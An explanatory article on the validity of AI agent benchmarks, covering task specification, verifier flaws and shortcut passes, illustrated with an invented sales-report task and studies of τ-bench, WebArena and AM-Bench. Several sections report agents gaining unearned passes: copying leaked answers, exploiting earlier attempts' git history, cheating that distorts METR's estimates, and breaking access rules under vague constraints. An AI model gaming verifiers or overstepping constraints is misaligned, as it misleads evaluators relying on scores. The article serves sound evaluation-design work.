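# Validity of agent benchmarks: task specification, shortcut solutions and verifier design for tool-using tasks

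## What is an agent benchmark task made of, and when is its score valid?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well AI agents do practical work with software. An agent here is a language model that works in several steps through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a programming interface, using the result of each action to choose the next. A typical task is to repair a bug in real code, change a customer's airline booking or edit files on a virtual desktop. After each attempt, a verifier, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the agent passed. The benchmark score is usually the share of attempts that pass.

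A benchmark score is valid when it supports the claim about capability that people draw from it, such as that an agent can fix bugs or handle bookings. The score itself is a count of verdicts on the agent's attempts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the output of a pipeline rather than a direct observation of capability. Someone builds the task, software records the attempt, a verifier scores it and a leaderboard reports the result. An error at any of these stages changes the number.

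### The parts of a task

*SkillsBench* (2026) tests how much add-on packages of guidance help agents. Each task has four components, and other benchmarks use a similar layout. The instruction describes the objective, constraints and expected output. The environment is the files, applications, databases and network access available to the agent. *SkillsBench* supplies it as a container, an isolated, disposable system that gives every attempt the same clean start. The reference solution comes from the task's author and shows that the task can be solved. In *SkillsBench*, the verifier is a set of test scripts.

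The agent also needs tools, and a harness connects the model to them. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and records what it does. The record of one attempt, with every action and observation in order, is called the trajectory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same model can therefore score higher or lower in a different harness.

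Creating even one agent benchmark task takes a lot of work. For a customer-service task, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), the task author has to write the instruction, configure the environment, derive a correct sequence of tool calls, and confirm that the intended end state is consistent and reachable by an agent.

### An invented example: the monthly sales report

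This example and its figures are invented. The agent's instruction is to write the company's net sales for March, by region, to report.csv, following the company's reporting policy. The environment contains the policy document and two data sources. The billing ledger is a database that the finance department keeps. The sales tracker is a spreadsheet in which sales staff enter orders as they close them, and they rarely remove orders that customers later cancel. Under the policy, the ledger is the authoritative source.

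The ledger and the tracker match for three of the four regions. For the South region, the ledger shows $310,000 and the tracker shows $370,000 because a customer cancelled a $60,000 order. The company totals are therefore $1,180,000 in the ledger and $1,240,000 in the tracker. The target capability, meaning the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, is to identify which source is authoritative and compute the figures from it.

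A careful author tests the verifier before any agent attempts the task. *FACET* (2026), a system that generates command-line tasks automatically, first runs the verifier in a clean container where nobody has done any work, and the verifier must return 0. It then runs the reference solution in another clean container, where the verifier must return 1. If either check fails, the system traces the defect to the instruction, the environment, the solution or the verifier, repairs it and repeats the procedure, for at most five rounds. For the sales report, the reference solution could be a short script that queries the ledger and writes the file. The two checks expose a verifier that passes everything or nothing, but they test only an empty folder and the author's own answer, and an agent could write many reports that fall between the two.

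To run an attempt, the harness starts a fresh container, gives the model the instruction and a list of tools, and runs each command the model issues. A competent agent lists the files, opens the tracker, finds the ledger, reads the policy to decide which of the two to use, queries the ledger, adds up the invoices, writes report.csv and says it has finished. The harness then starts the verifier, which opens report.csv and compares the four regional figures with those from the reference solution. They match, so the agent passes. The agent's closing message doesn't affect the verdict. In Anthropic's example of the same distinction, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

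The verifier here compares the final state of the files or database records with the state a correct attempt would leave behind. Benchmarks also use text matching, which looks for an expected string in the agent's answer. Tests on code run the software the agent wrote or changed and check how it behaves. A model judge is a language or vision model that judges the result, usually with a rubric (a written list of criteria).

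### Why an agent is harder to grade than an exam

Agents are harder to grade than candidates in a multiple-choice exam, where the key has one letter per question and the candidate can change only the answer sheet. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the extra difficulty to two differences: agent tasks have a complex setup, and their outcomes have no fixed form.

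A complex setup can leak information that helps an agent unfairly. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of changes to a code project) left behind by earlier attempts. The setup can also break when websites change, passwords expire or services stop responding, causing an agent to fail at something it could otherwise have done.

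The harness can also fail, sometimes without any visible sign. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public leaderboard for a benchmark in which agents serve an airline's customers. On tasks involving the airline's database, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent designed for that benchmark. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the verifier, so only about half of its attempts received a verdict, and the leaderboard recorded the others as failures. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the attempts without verdicts, the pooled gap closed without a new run of either agent. A reader of the original scores could have mistakenly attributed the gap to the agent's generality.

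The outcome may be a file, a patch (a set of changes to source code) or an altered database, and there is rarely just one correct version. Keren and colleagues note that under final-state comparison, any trajectory that ends in the target state is correct. But the task's author still has to foresee which end states should pass, and agents sometimes find one that the author missed. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 discovered a loophole in the airline's policy and found a better solution for the customer than the expected one, but the verifier recorded a failure.

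### Two conditions for a valid score

Zhu and colleagues define validity through two conditions, each of them an "if and only if". Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means that the verifier says "pass" if and only if the agent accomplished the task. Together they make a chain, in which the double arrow stands for "if and only if":

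target capability ⇔ task success ⇔ pass

When both links hold, a pass shows that the agent has the capability and a failure shows that it lacks it. Each link must hold in both directions, so there are four possible breaks, and the sales report can illustrate all of them.

Suppose no customer had cancelled an order in March. The tracker and the ledger would then agree everywhere, and an agent could write a correct report from the first spreadsheet it found, without asking which source counted. Task validity fails here because the agent can take a shortcut, which is any route to a pass that does not need the target capability. Task validity also fails if the ledger's password has expired, because an agent that knows it should use the ledger would still fail, and the environment would be the cause.

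Outcome validity can fail when the verifier is too lenient. Suppose the author, to allow for rounding, has the verifier compare only the company total and accept anything within 10 per cent. The tracker's total is about 5 per cent too high, so a report that uses the tracker passes even though it is the wrong source. This is a false pass, in which the verifier accepts an outcome that does not accomplish the task. *FACET*'s two checks would not have caught it, because an empty folder still scores 0 and the reference solution still scores 1.

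A verifier can also be too strict. If it searches the file for "310000" and the agent has written "310,000.00", it rejects a correct report, which is a false failure. If the instruction had required plain digits, the failure would be genuine, because Zhu and colleagues count breaking a stated format requirement as a real error by the agent. Leaderboards don't distinguish between these failures, so Dong and colleagues had to go back to the trajectories, including screenshots, to separate genuine failures from correct work that the verifier had rejected and from tasks that no agent could have completed.

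A benchmark can only approximate the two conditions, partly because capability is a matter of degree. An agent that always picks the right source may still make an arithmetic error one time in ten, which is why Anthropic recommends several attempts at each task. Existing benchmarks fall further short. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used ones and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

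Task validity is also the harder condition to demonstrate. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualise scientific data, adopts both conditions. It tests outcome validity with experiments, including a comparison of model verdicts with human ones. For task validity it offers mainly an argument from design, based on a taxonomy of the capabilities such agents need and labels showing which of them each task requires. These labels record what a task's author intended, so they cannot rule out shortcuts that the author did not have in mind. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement this way: a score supports a claim about a capability only when the whole evaluation, including everything the agent can read or alter, keeps that capability necessary for success.

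### False passes and unearned passes

In the original sales report task, with the cancelled order and a strict verifier, the author might leave the file of expected figures in a folder that the agent can read, and the agent might find it and copy the numbers into report.csv. Every figure would be right, so the verifier would be correct to accept the report, and outcome validity would hold. But the attempt would provide no evidence that the agent can tell an authoritative source from a provisional one.

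This is an unearned pass, a pass that does not reflect the intended work. Every false pass is unearned, but the copied report is an unearned pass that is not false. A stricter verifier would fail the report based on the tracker. However, no check on report.csv can distinguish a copied report from an honest one, because the files are identical. Evaluators have to read the trajectory to detect the copying, or prevent it by keeping the answer out of the agent's reach.

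To judge how much such a leak matters, Shao and colleagues ask whether the evaluation exposed something relevant to the score, whether the agent used it, and whether that made the result misleading. An exposed answer file that the agent never opens does not invalidate the attempt. Where a comparison is possible, they measure the distortion as a gap, G = S_exploit − S_intended, where S_exploit is the agent's score using the shortcut and S_intended is its score on the same task without it. Suppose the agent that copied the figures tries again without the answer file. If it relies on the tracker and fails, G = 1 − 0 = 1, and the leak accounts for the entire score. If it goes to the ledger and succeeds, G = 1 − 1 = 0, so the leak did not inflate the score, although the first attempt still proved nothing about the agent's skill.

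Copying the exposed figures is reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the verifier or environment to gain a pass against the task's intent. An agent can also gain an unearned pass by mistake, without reward hacking, as when it takes the tracker for the right source and its answer falls within a weak verifier's 10 per cent tolerance. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) limits the term to exploits that need only the access a normal evaluation provides. This excludes what it calls developer-assisted cheating, in which a developer deliberately passes answers to the agent.

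Many evaluators call this behaviour cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides it into solution contamination, where the agent finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Their definition does not require the agent to intend to cheat. The center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. Whether the model understood that a solution was out of bounds is a separate question, important for other reasons. NIST adds that loopholes unfairly penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions. In the sales example, an honest agent that makes one addition error ranks below the agent that copied the answers.

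### What depends on the score

Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies advertise new models with their scores on coding benchmarks, and that other companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidelines in January 2026, also lists procurement among the decisions that evaluations inform.

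Safety assessments rely partly on the same kind of evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses capability evaluations of public models to judge how far AI might accelerate AI research. The results of such evaluations can depend heavily on how unearned passes are counted. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, when they were excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement,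 but to do so it had to rely on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Verifiers are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and returns a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as a trend during training in which reward rises while performance on the true objective falls. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) documents faulty verifiers in a collection of training environments for command-line agents. Some gave full reward to agents that had exploited leaked answers or missing checks, and others gave nothing for correct solutions. A model trained on a random sample of 3,500 environments from that unfiltered collection scored clearly worse on average across four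 benchmarks than the paper's own model. If developers trained an agent on the sales report task with its 10 per cent tolerance, the agent would earn full reward every time by using the tracker and would gain nothing more by learning to open the ledger.

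## What must a task statement say, and what happens when it leaves something out?

A task statement has to give a competent agent enough information to work out which outcomes will pass, but not all of it has to be in the instruction. In the invented sales report task, the instruction names the file to write, and a policy document in the environment specifies which source to use. If that document were deleted and nothing else changed, the agent would have to guess whether to use the ledger or the tracker.

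### Goal, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information in a specification into three kinds. The goal is the final state or deliverable, including what counts as finished. Context covers the inputs, sources and practical details the agent needs to produce and submit the result. Constraints limit how the agent works by specifying what it may open or change, what needs approval and what must stay as it is. For the sales report, the goal is March net sales by region in report.csv, the context is the ledger, tracker and policy, and a constraint might forbid changes to the ledger.

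Each kind can be ambiguous, so that several readings are reasonable, or it can lack a key part. These examples of the six gaps come from three AM-Bench tasks.

| Information and task | Full version | Ambiguous version | Missing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: summarise a file | Count the lines in a named file and submit the number | Pick "a suitable summary" of the file | Names the file but requests nothing |
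| Context: write a sales report | Use only the authoritative source, and submit in the format shown | Use the "available task sources" to work out the context | Drops the guidance on choosing a source, and the tool and file names for submitting |
| Constraints: schedule customer meetings | Do not open protected profiles or validation packets | Do not retrieve clearly secret material, although tool descriptions present the protected files as part of submitting | Drops the ban, and invites the agent to use any such material that "appears useful" |

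A task statement can lose a detail and still read as complete. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the age range, it becomes a request to find all users, which is a sensible task, but an agent that carries it out perfectly will fail the original verifier. To learn which omissions matter, they ran agents on shortened instructions. Of 233 shortened versions of simulated office tasks, agents failed every time on 146 and had mixed results on 54. On 15, they reliably supplied the missing information themselves, and the remaining 18 had become new tasks.

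### How the gaps changed agents' results

Huang and colleagues built AM-Bench to measure the effect of each gap separately. They adapted 48 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench and prepared seven versions of each, one fully specified and six with a gap. Five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

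The verifiers applied the requirements of the full version to all seven versions. They scored completion (whether the agent produced the required result and took the required steps) separately from compliance (whether it stayed within the constraints). A run counted as a success only if it achieved both. The last column of the table shows the estimated success if someone had answered the agents' questions.

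| Version of the task | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
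| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, while compliance stayed above 90 per cent. Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points and increased token use the most, with agents processing about 66,600 more tokens (units of text) per run than on the full version. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents used some of these extra tokens to locate and compare possible sources. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points.

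The losses in completion partly reflect the study's design. Nobody replied to the agents, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what was wanted scored zero for completion. Completion also required specific steps, which made it a stricter measure than a check of the result. In one run the output passed its checks, but the agent failed on completion because it skipped a call that lists the available tools and used a preview dashboard instead.

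A verifier that checks only the final output would miss most of the rule violations caused by unclear constraints. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full version, but every completed run broke a rule. In one task, which asked for a report on website access logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran in two harnesses with either full or ambiguous constraints and produced twelve byte-identical reports. A file comparison would pass all twelve, even though the agent broke the access rules in five of the runs.

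Rankings can also depend on whether completion or success is measured. When constraints were ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Flash led GLM-5.3 by 5.0 points on completion but trailed it by 12.7 points on success. A benchmark meant to cover limits on the agent's conduct therefore needs a verifier with a record of the agent's actions and a definition of success that includes compliance.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found a similar problem in software operations, such as deleting old branches of a code project or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks and kept the environment and the correct action fixed. Agents changed the wrong object, went further than necessary or did both in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent. The main cause of wrong targets was a vague reference, such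 as "the old one", when several objects fitted the description. A loose check for completion could pass an agent that deleted the wrong branch, because a branch was still deleted.

AM-Bench's zero for missing constraints reflects a response to misleading encouragement as well as to a missing rule. The meeting request in the first table encouraged the agent to use validation material, and the tool descriptions no longer warned that this material was privileged.

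The verifiers also enforced constraints that the agent had never seen. This suits a study of what happens when users forget to state their rules, because those rules exist whether or not the agent knows them. It would be unfair in an ordinary benchmark, because an agent that followed the whole instruction would still fail, and this would not be evidence that it lacked the capability being tested.

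### What clarifying questions could recover

To estimate the value of questions, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent had asked for information or permission and replaced its result with the average for the same model, harness and task on the full version. For one run, the estimate is

J_clar = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not, and F is the share of the matching full-version runs that succeeded. Suppose an agent asked a question and then failed, and the same system succeeded in two of its three attempts at the full version. The estimate replaces the 0 with 2/3. Had the agent not asked, the 0 would stand.

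Asking questions helped agents most when the goal was missing. They asked in 31.8 per cent of those runs, and estimated success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. When constraints were missing, they asked in 4.9 per cent of runs, and estimated success rose from zero to 3.2 per cent. An instruction can look complete without its constraints, so an agent has less reason to ask about them than about a missing deliverable. The estimates can overstate the improvement because they assume that the answer restores everything the agent lacked, and they ignore any rule the agent broke before asking.

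To measure the effect of real replies, Pu and colleagues let agents question a simulated user that had the deleted details. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task in one tool-use set. Deleting two pieces of information reduced its success rate to 38.7 per cent, and being able to ask questions raised it by 41.9 percentage points. The other four models gained between 27.4 and 37.1 points from asking.

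They also observed that vague wording can be worse than a deletion, because a phrase such as "the file" leads agents into confident mistakes, while an obvious gap might prompt a question. In AM-Bench's observed results, however, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information for all three kinds. In the estimates with answers, ambiguous goals lowered success more than missing ones. Much of the extra harm from a missing goal may therefore come from having no one to ask, as is usual in a benchmark.

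### Writing the instruction

Incomplete instructions can also change which agent ranks highest. On AM-Bench's full versions, the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest success rates. On average across the six incomplete versions, they ranked fourth and fifth out of five. A benchmark's author has to keep such gaps out unless the benchmark is meant to test how agents handle missing information.

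Ivan Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) argues that authors go wrong by writing tasks as if they were prompts. Prompt writers repeat themselves, add emphasis and give hints because they want the agent to succeed. A benchmark task is meant to test whether the agent can succeed, so its author should describe the end result once, clearly, and leave the steps to the agent.

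Bercovich's own example is a task to install Windows XP. The instruction is short. The agent must install and run the system in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), save the machine's disk at a given location, name the administrator account tb-admin and make the screen viewable remotely. The agent has finished when the machine is at the login screen and the remote view works.

The instruction leaves out the steps, but an expert could work them out from the stated goal. A person normally has to click through the Windows XP installation, so the agent has to rebuild the installation disc with a file of prepared answers. If any answer is missing, a window appears and the installation stalls. After starting the installation, the agent has to wait 30 to 60 minutes, recognise from the growth of the disk that the installation has finished, and restart the machine without the disc.

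Bercovich's second requirement is that any solution that meets the instruction should pass the tests. The XP verifier searches the virtual disk for 12 Windows system files, compares the screen with reference pictures of the login screen, and looks for the picture for the new user account, tb-admin. The first two checks follow closely from the instruction. The account picture is weaker evidence because, according to Bercovich, it exists only if particular setup scripts ran during installation. An agent that created tb-admin another way could meet the instruction and still fail.

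*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives a rough test for this requirement. Two experts read the instruction and each write a verifier, and any solution that passes one should pass the other. "Report the March sales" would fail, because one expert's verifier might include cancelled sales and the other's might exclude them. Some vague bug reports in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real code repairs, have the same weakness. When an instruction permits several reasonable approaches, the task writer must either make the verifier accept them all or tighten the wording. Bercovich usually prefers to tighten the wording, because verifiers are harder to get right.

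In a correction to *AstaBench* (2025), its benchmark for scientific research agents, Ai2 changed the instructions for the paper-search tasks to reflect the scoring criteria more fairly. General-purpose agents then scored higher on one task, and results on another were mixed.

More detail can also make a task worse. Describing an intricate output format at length creates what Bercovich calls clerical difficulty, where agents fail because they put a dollar sign in an amount field or wrap a list in an extra label. In a benchmark meant to test source selection, an agent that used the ledger's figures but added a dollar sign would score zero, the same as an agent that used the tracker. The score would then partly measure formatting, even if the instruction stated the format.

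Task authors easily overlook gaps in their own instructions because they already know the answer. Bercovich therefore reads the reference solution for knowledge that the agent could not obtain. For example, the solution to a decryption task may already contain the key, or the solution to an invoice-cleaning task may correct exactly the misspellings that its author planted. A sound reference solution to a diagnostic task runs the commands that reveal the fault before repairing it. *FACET*'s trial run of the reference solution can't detect this problem, because a solution that just writes down the answer will pass.

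### How much should the author specify?

Leaving information out of a task statement is an easy way to make the task look difficult. Bercovich describes task writers who start with an instruction that works and remove words until agents fail. In AM-Bench, removing the goal lowered the success rate from 76.5 to 12.5 per cent without making the underlying work any harder.

The opposite concern is that a complete specification leaves nothing to test except implementation. In *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Wu describes an argument over a scientific task that asks an agent to model photosynthesis in a leaf and the opening of its pores. The instruction didn't name the model or give its constants. While checking whether the task was fair, Wu's AI agent replaced some constants and equations in the reference solution with alternatives, some of them defensible in plant science.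 Several of the changed versions failed the verifier badly.

Wu still opposed adding the constants. Current agents are very good at turning a full set of equations and parameters into a program, so a task that supplied everything would test only coding. Scientists need to know which equations apply and how to find their parameters in the literature, and an agent with internet access can be expected to do the same.

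Both sides have a point. If the task states every constant, an agent can pass without the scientific skill, which weakens task validity. But if it doesn't say which scientific model to use, an expert who chooses another accepted model can do correct work and still fail, which weakens outcome validity. The original instruction also fails Bercovich's two-expert test, because each expert could write a verifier around a different model.

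Wu proposed naming the model family but leaving out its equations and constants. The instruction would specify a Collatz-style photosynthesis model with the Ball-Berry model of leaf pores, as used in the Community Land Model (CLM), which simulates vegetation and soil for climate research. It would also state whether the light measurements were in the form the model uses. The agent would know what to reconstruct but would still have to find the parameters, connect the equations and solve them.

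This works only if the name identifies a single model. "CLM" alone would not, because version 5 calculates the opening of the pores with the Medlyn model and earlier versions used Ball-Berry, according to *Stomatal Resistance and Photosynthesis* in the CLM5 documentation. Wu's fuller wording rules out the Medlyn model, but it also has to lead experts to one set of constants, or to sets whose results all fall within the verifier's tolerance. Wu proposes running the agents again on the revised task but reports no results.

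Bercovich has met the same disagreement in reviews, and asks authors who defend an unstated choice as standard in the field to cite an authoritative source. Bercovich also suggests adding the disputed fact to the instruction and running the agents again. If a very hard task becomes very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew that fact. For the photosynthesis task, adding the model's name would be more informative than adding its constants. If the name made the task easy, the agents had mostly been failing because they chose a different model. If the constants made it easy, the agents might have been struggling to find them in the literature, and Wu counts finding the constants as part of the skill.

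How much a task statement should specify therefore depends on the capability being tested. AM-Bench's full sales task includes an instruction to use only the authoritative source, which is fair because the task tests whether the agent can produce the report. The same instruction would invalidate the invented sales task, which tests whether the agent can work out the right source from the policy document.

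A benchmark can also vary the amount of guidance and measure the difference in scores. *ASI-Bench* (2026) contains 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields, each at several levels of guidance. One level omits the full procedure, and the next also omits the remaining advice on method, while the objective, the data and the scoring criteria stay the same. A drop in score between levels indicates how much the agent relied on guidance, provided that the fixed criteria accept every sound method an unguided agent might choose.

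For its third version, Terminal-Bench has experts in each field check that a task's instruction and verifier agree and that the task specifies neither too little nor too much. The first release of its science edition, in August 2026, kept 70 of 920 proposed tasks, and Terminal-Bench plans to retire any that later prove underspecified. At the time, the best model solved 30 per cent of them. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard now lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1 per cent. If the agent passed those tasks legitimately, most of the tasks must have contained or pointed to enough information to solve them, since a model is unlikely to guess an author's unstated choices that often.

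## How can an agent pass by doing nothing, guessing or giving a partial answer?

An agent can pass without doing the work whenever the verifier accepts outcomes the task's author didn't mean to accept. Clear and complete instructions don't prevent this, because the verdict depends only on what the verifier checks.

Let the acceptance set A be all the outcomes that should count as success, and let V be the set of outcomes that the verifier accepts. Outcome validity holds when A and V are the same. An outcome in V but not in A is a false pass, and an outcome in A but not in V is a false failure.

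In the invented sales task, A contains only reports with the ledger's four regional figures. The lenient verifier checks only the company total and allows a 10 per cent error, so V contains every report whose figures add up to between $1,062,000 and $1,298,000. An agent can pass without opening any files, tampering with anything or finding a leaked answer if it writes $300,000 for each region, which gives a total of $1,200,000.

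Verifiers often accept outcomes that don't correctly complete the task because they check only part of what the agent did. Outcomes that match in that part get the same verdict, even if they differ greatly elsewhere.

### Doing nothing in τ-bench

In τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The verifier compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces. On some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for required text.

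Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does never replying or wrongly telling the customer that the refund is on its way. If the task has no required text, an agent that does any of these three things passes.

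Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks by doing nothing. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent on the airline tasks, which is lower than doing nothing.

Repeated attempts did not expose the problem. τ-bench measures reliability with pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes in all of k attempts. Real agents usually score lower as k rises. Sierra reports that on the benchmark's newer banking tasks, GPT-5.2 passed 25.5 per cent of tasks on one attempt but only 9.3 per cent on all four attempts. The do-nothing agent looks perfectly reliable because it behaves identically every time, so its score stays at 38 per cent for any k.

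In a further 2 per cent of airline tasks and 3.6 per cent of retail tasks, the expected answer was text copied from the database, and the verifier only checked that the reply contained it. Some of these answers were as short as "4", which a random reply might contain. An agent that printed the whole database always included the right text, and it scored 40 per cent on airline tasks and 9.6 per cent on retail tasks.

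The database comparison works well when a task requires a change to the database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed a successful τ-bench trajectory through the official verifier, which passed it but failed versions in which one database entry or the required answer was wrong. The same study found that an empty trajectory passed 5 of 115 retail tasks (4.3 per cent), slightly below the 6 per cent that Zhu and colleagues reported.

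The refusal tasks test whether an agent avoids forbidden changes, since an agent that gives in and issues a forbidden refund will fail them. On the Princeton-hosted leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline*, which covers models released between January and August 2025, 13 of the 26 entries scored below 38 per cent. Each of those 13 must have failed at least one task that the do-nothing agent passes. However, a pass on a refusal task is weak evidence that an agent understood the rules, because the do-nothing agent passes too.

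The limits of what a verifier checks can also affect research that uses its results. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' trajectories with successful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 96 per cent, while each extra or missing step of another kind, such as a lookup, cut them by 19 per cent. The paper concluded that failures come mainly from steps that change something. But a lookup does not change the database, so skipping one fails the task only if it leads to a wrong change or a missing answer. Some of the difference may therefore come from what the verifier checks.

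### What later versions of τ-bench fixed

Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but an agent can still pass some airline tasks by doing nothing. Sierra's March 2026 *τ³-Bench* announcement describes corrected reference actions, clearer tasks and tighter criteria, many of them based on an audit by Amazon. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* documentation reports more than 75 task fixes across the airline, retail and banking sets.

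The scoring method changed less. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the code of the October 2025 and March 2026 releases. Airline tasks kept the same two checks, one on the database and one on required text. For 112 of the 114 retail tasks, the newer release adds a model judge that checks written statements about the conversation, but only 40 of those tasks have any statements to check.

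*Veritas* (2026) tested the official verifier on 146 airline and banking tasks. For each task, it ran the reference solution, an empty attempt, two equivalent correct solutions and several near-misses. The verifier classified all of them correctly on 89 tasks. On 24 tasks, all from the airline set, it did not distinguish a correct run from an empty attempt.

The airline set has 50 tasks, so the do-nothing agent would now pass 48 per cent of them, up from 38 per cent. Corrected answer keys may explain part of the increase. Cuadron and colleagues describe a task whose original reference solution gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither. The corrected solution looks up the customer's details and changes nothing, so the do-nothing agent now passes a task it used to fail.

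Current models score far higher than those on the old leaderboard. Sierra reports that the best ones routinely exceed 80 per cent on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page listed GPT-5.1 at 80 per cent on the airline tasks in November 2026. A score of 80 per cent on 50 tasks means 40 passes. If an agent could pass 24 of the tasks by doing nothing, that score guarantees only 16 passes on the 26 tasks that require a change or a specific answer, or 62 per cent. The agent may well have done better on those 26 tasks, but readers can't tell from the total score. Separate scores for the two groups would show how it did on each.

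### Irrelevant text and empty replies in WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks that test agents on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Zhu and colleagues found several ways its verifiers could accept work that did not answer the question.

Like τ-bench, WebArena checked some answers by searching for an expected string and ignoring the rest of the reply. An agent could therefore list many possible answers and pass if one was right. Other tasks had no answer, and the agent was supposed to report "N/A". A model judge also accepted an empty reply, so an agent that did nothing passed 4.4 per cent of tasks.

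The model judge could also miss a wrong answer. One task asked how long it would take to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The expected answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge passed it. Zhu and colleagues estimated that faults in text matching and the model judge inflated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. The inflation was much greater in τ-bench's airline set, where far more of the tasks had an empty expected outcome.

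ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* is a repaired version of WebArena that keeps the websites but replaces the substring searches and the model judge. The agent must return a structured record of what kind of operation it performed, whether it succeeded and what data it found. A program converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard form and compares them with the expected values. It also checks a log of the traffic between the browser and the website.

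The new format catches some partial work. If a task asks for data and the agent opens the right page but never reports what is on it, the original verifier could pass the attempt because it checked only the page. The repaired verifier fails it because the record has to describe a retrieval. *WebArena Verified*, the paper that accompanies the new format, also adds a check on the site's stored data for tasks that change a website.

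An empty reply no longer passes either, since it contains no record. When a task is impossible, agents must now report a specific reason, such as a missing item or a lack of permission. This makes a lucky guess less likely, but an agent could still report "not found" without searching. To rule that out, the verifier would need evidence of a search, which the traffic log could supply.

*LoWAgent* (2026), a newer web benchmark for languages with little training data, still checks whether an answer contains an expected value, but it rejects any answer that also contains an alternative on an exclusion list. A list of guesses can therefore fail even if it includes the right value. When a task implies that only one thing should change, the verifier also checks for unintended changes. For impossible tasks, however, the agent only has to return "N/A", so an agent that always gave that answer would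 pass all of them.

### Test inputs that miss errors in KernelBench

Verifiers for code can have the same weakness even when they run the code. KernelBench asks an agent to rewrite an operation from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as a faster program for a graphics processor, called a kernel. The verifier runs the original and the new kernel on random inputs and compares the results. A contains the kernels that are correct on every input they should handle, while V contains those that match the original on the inputs tested.

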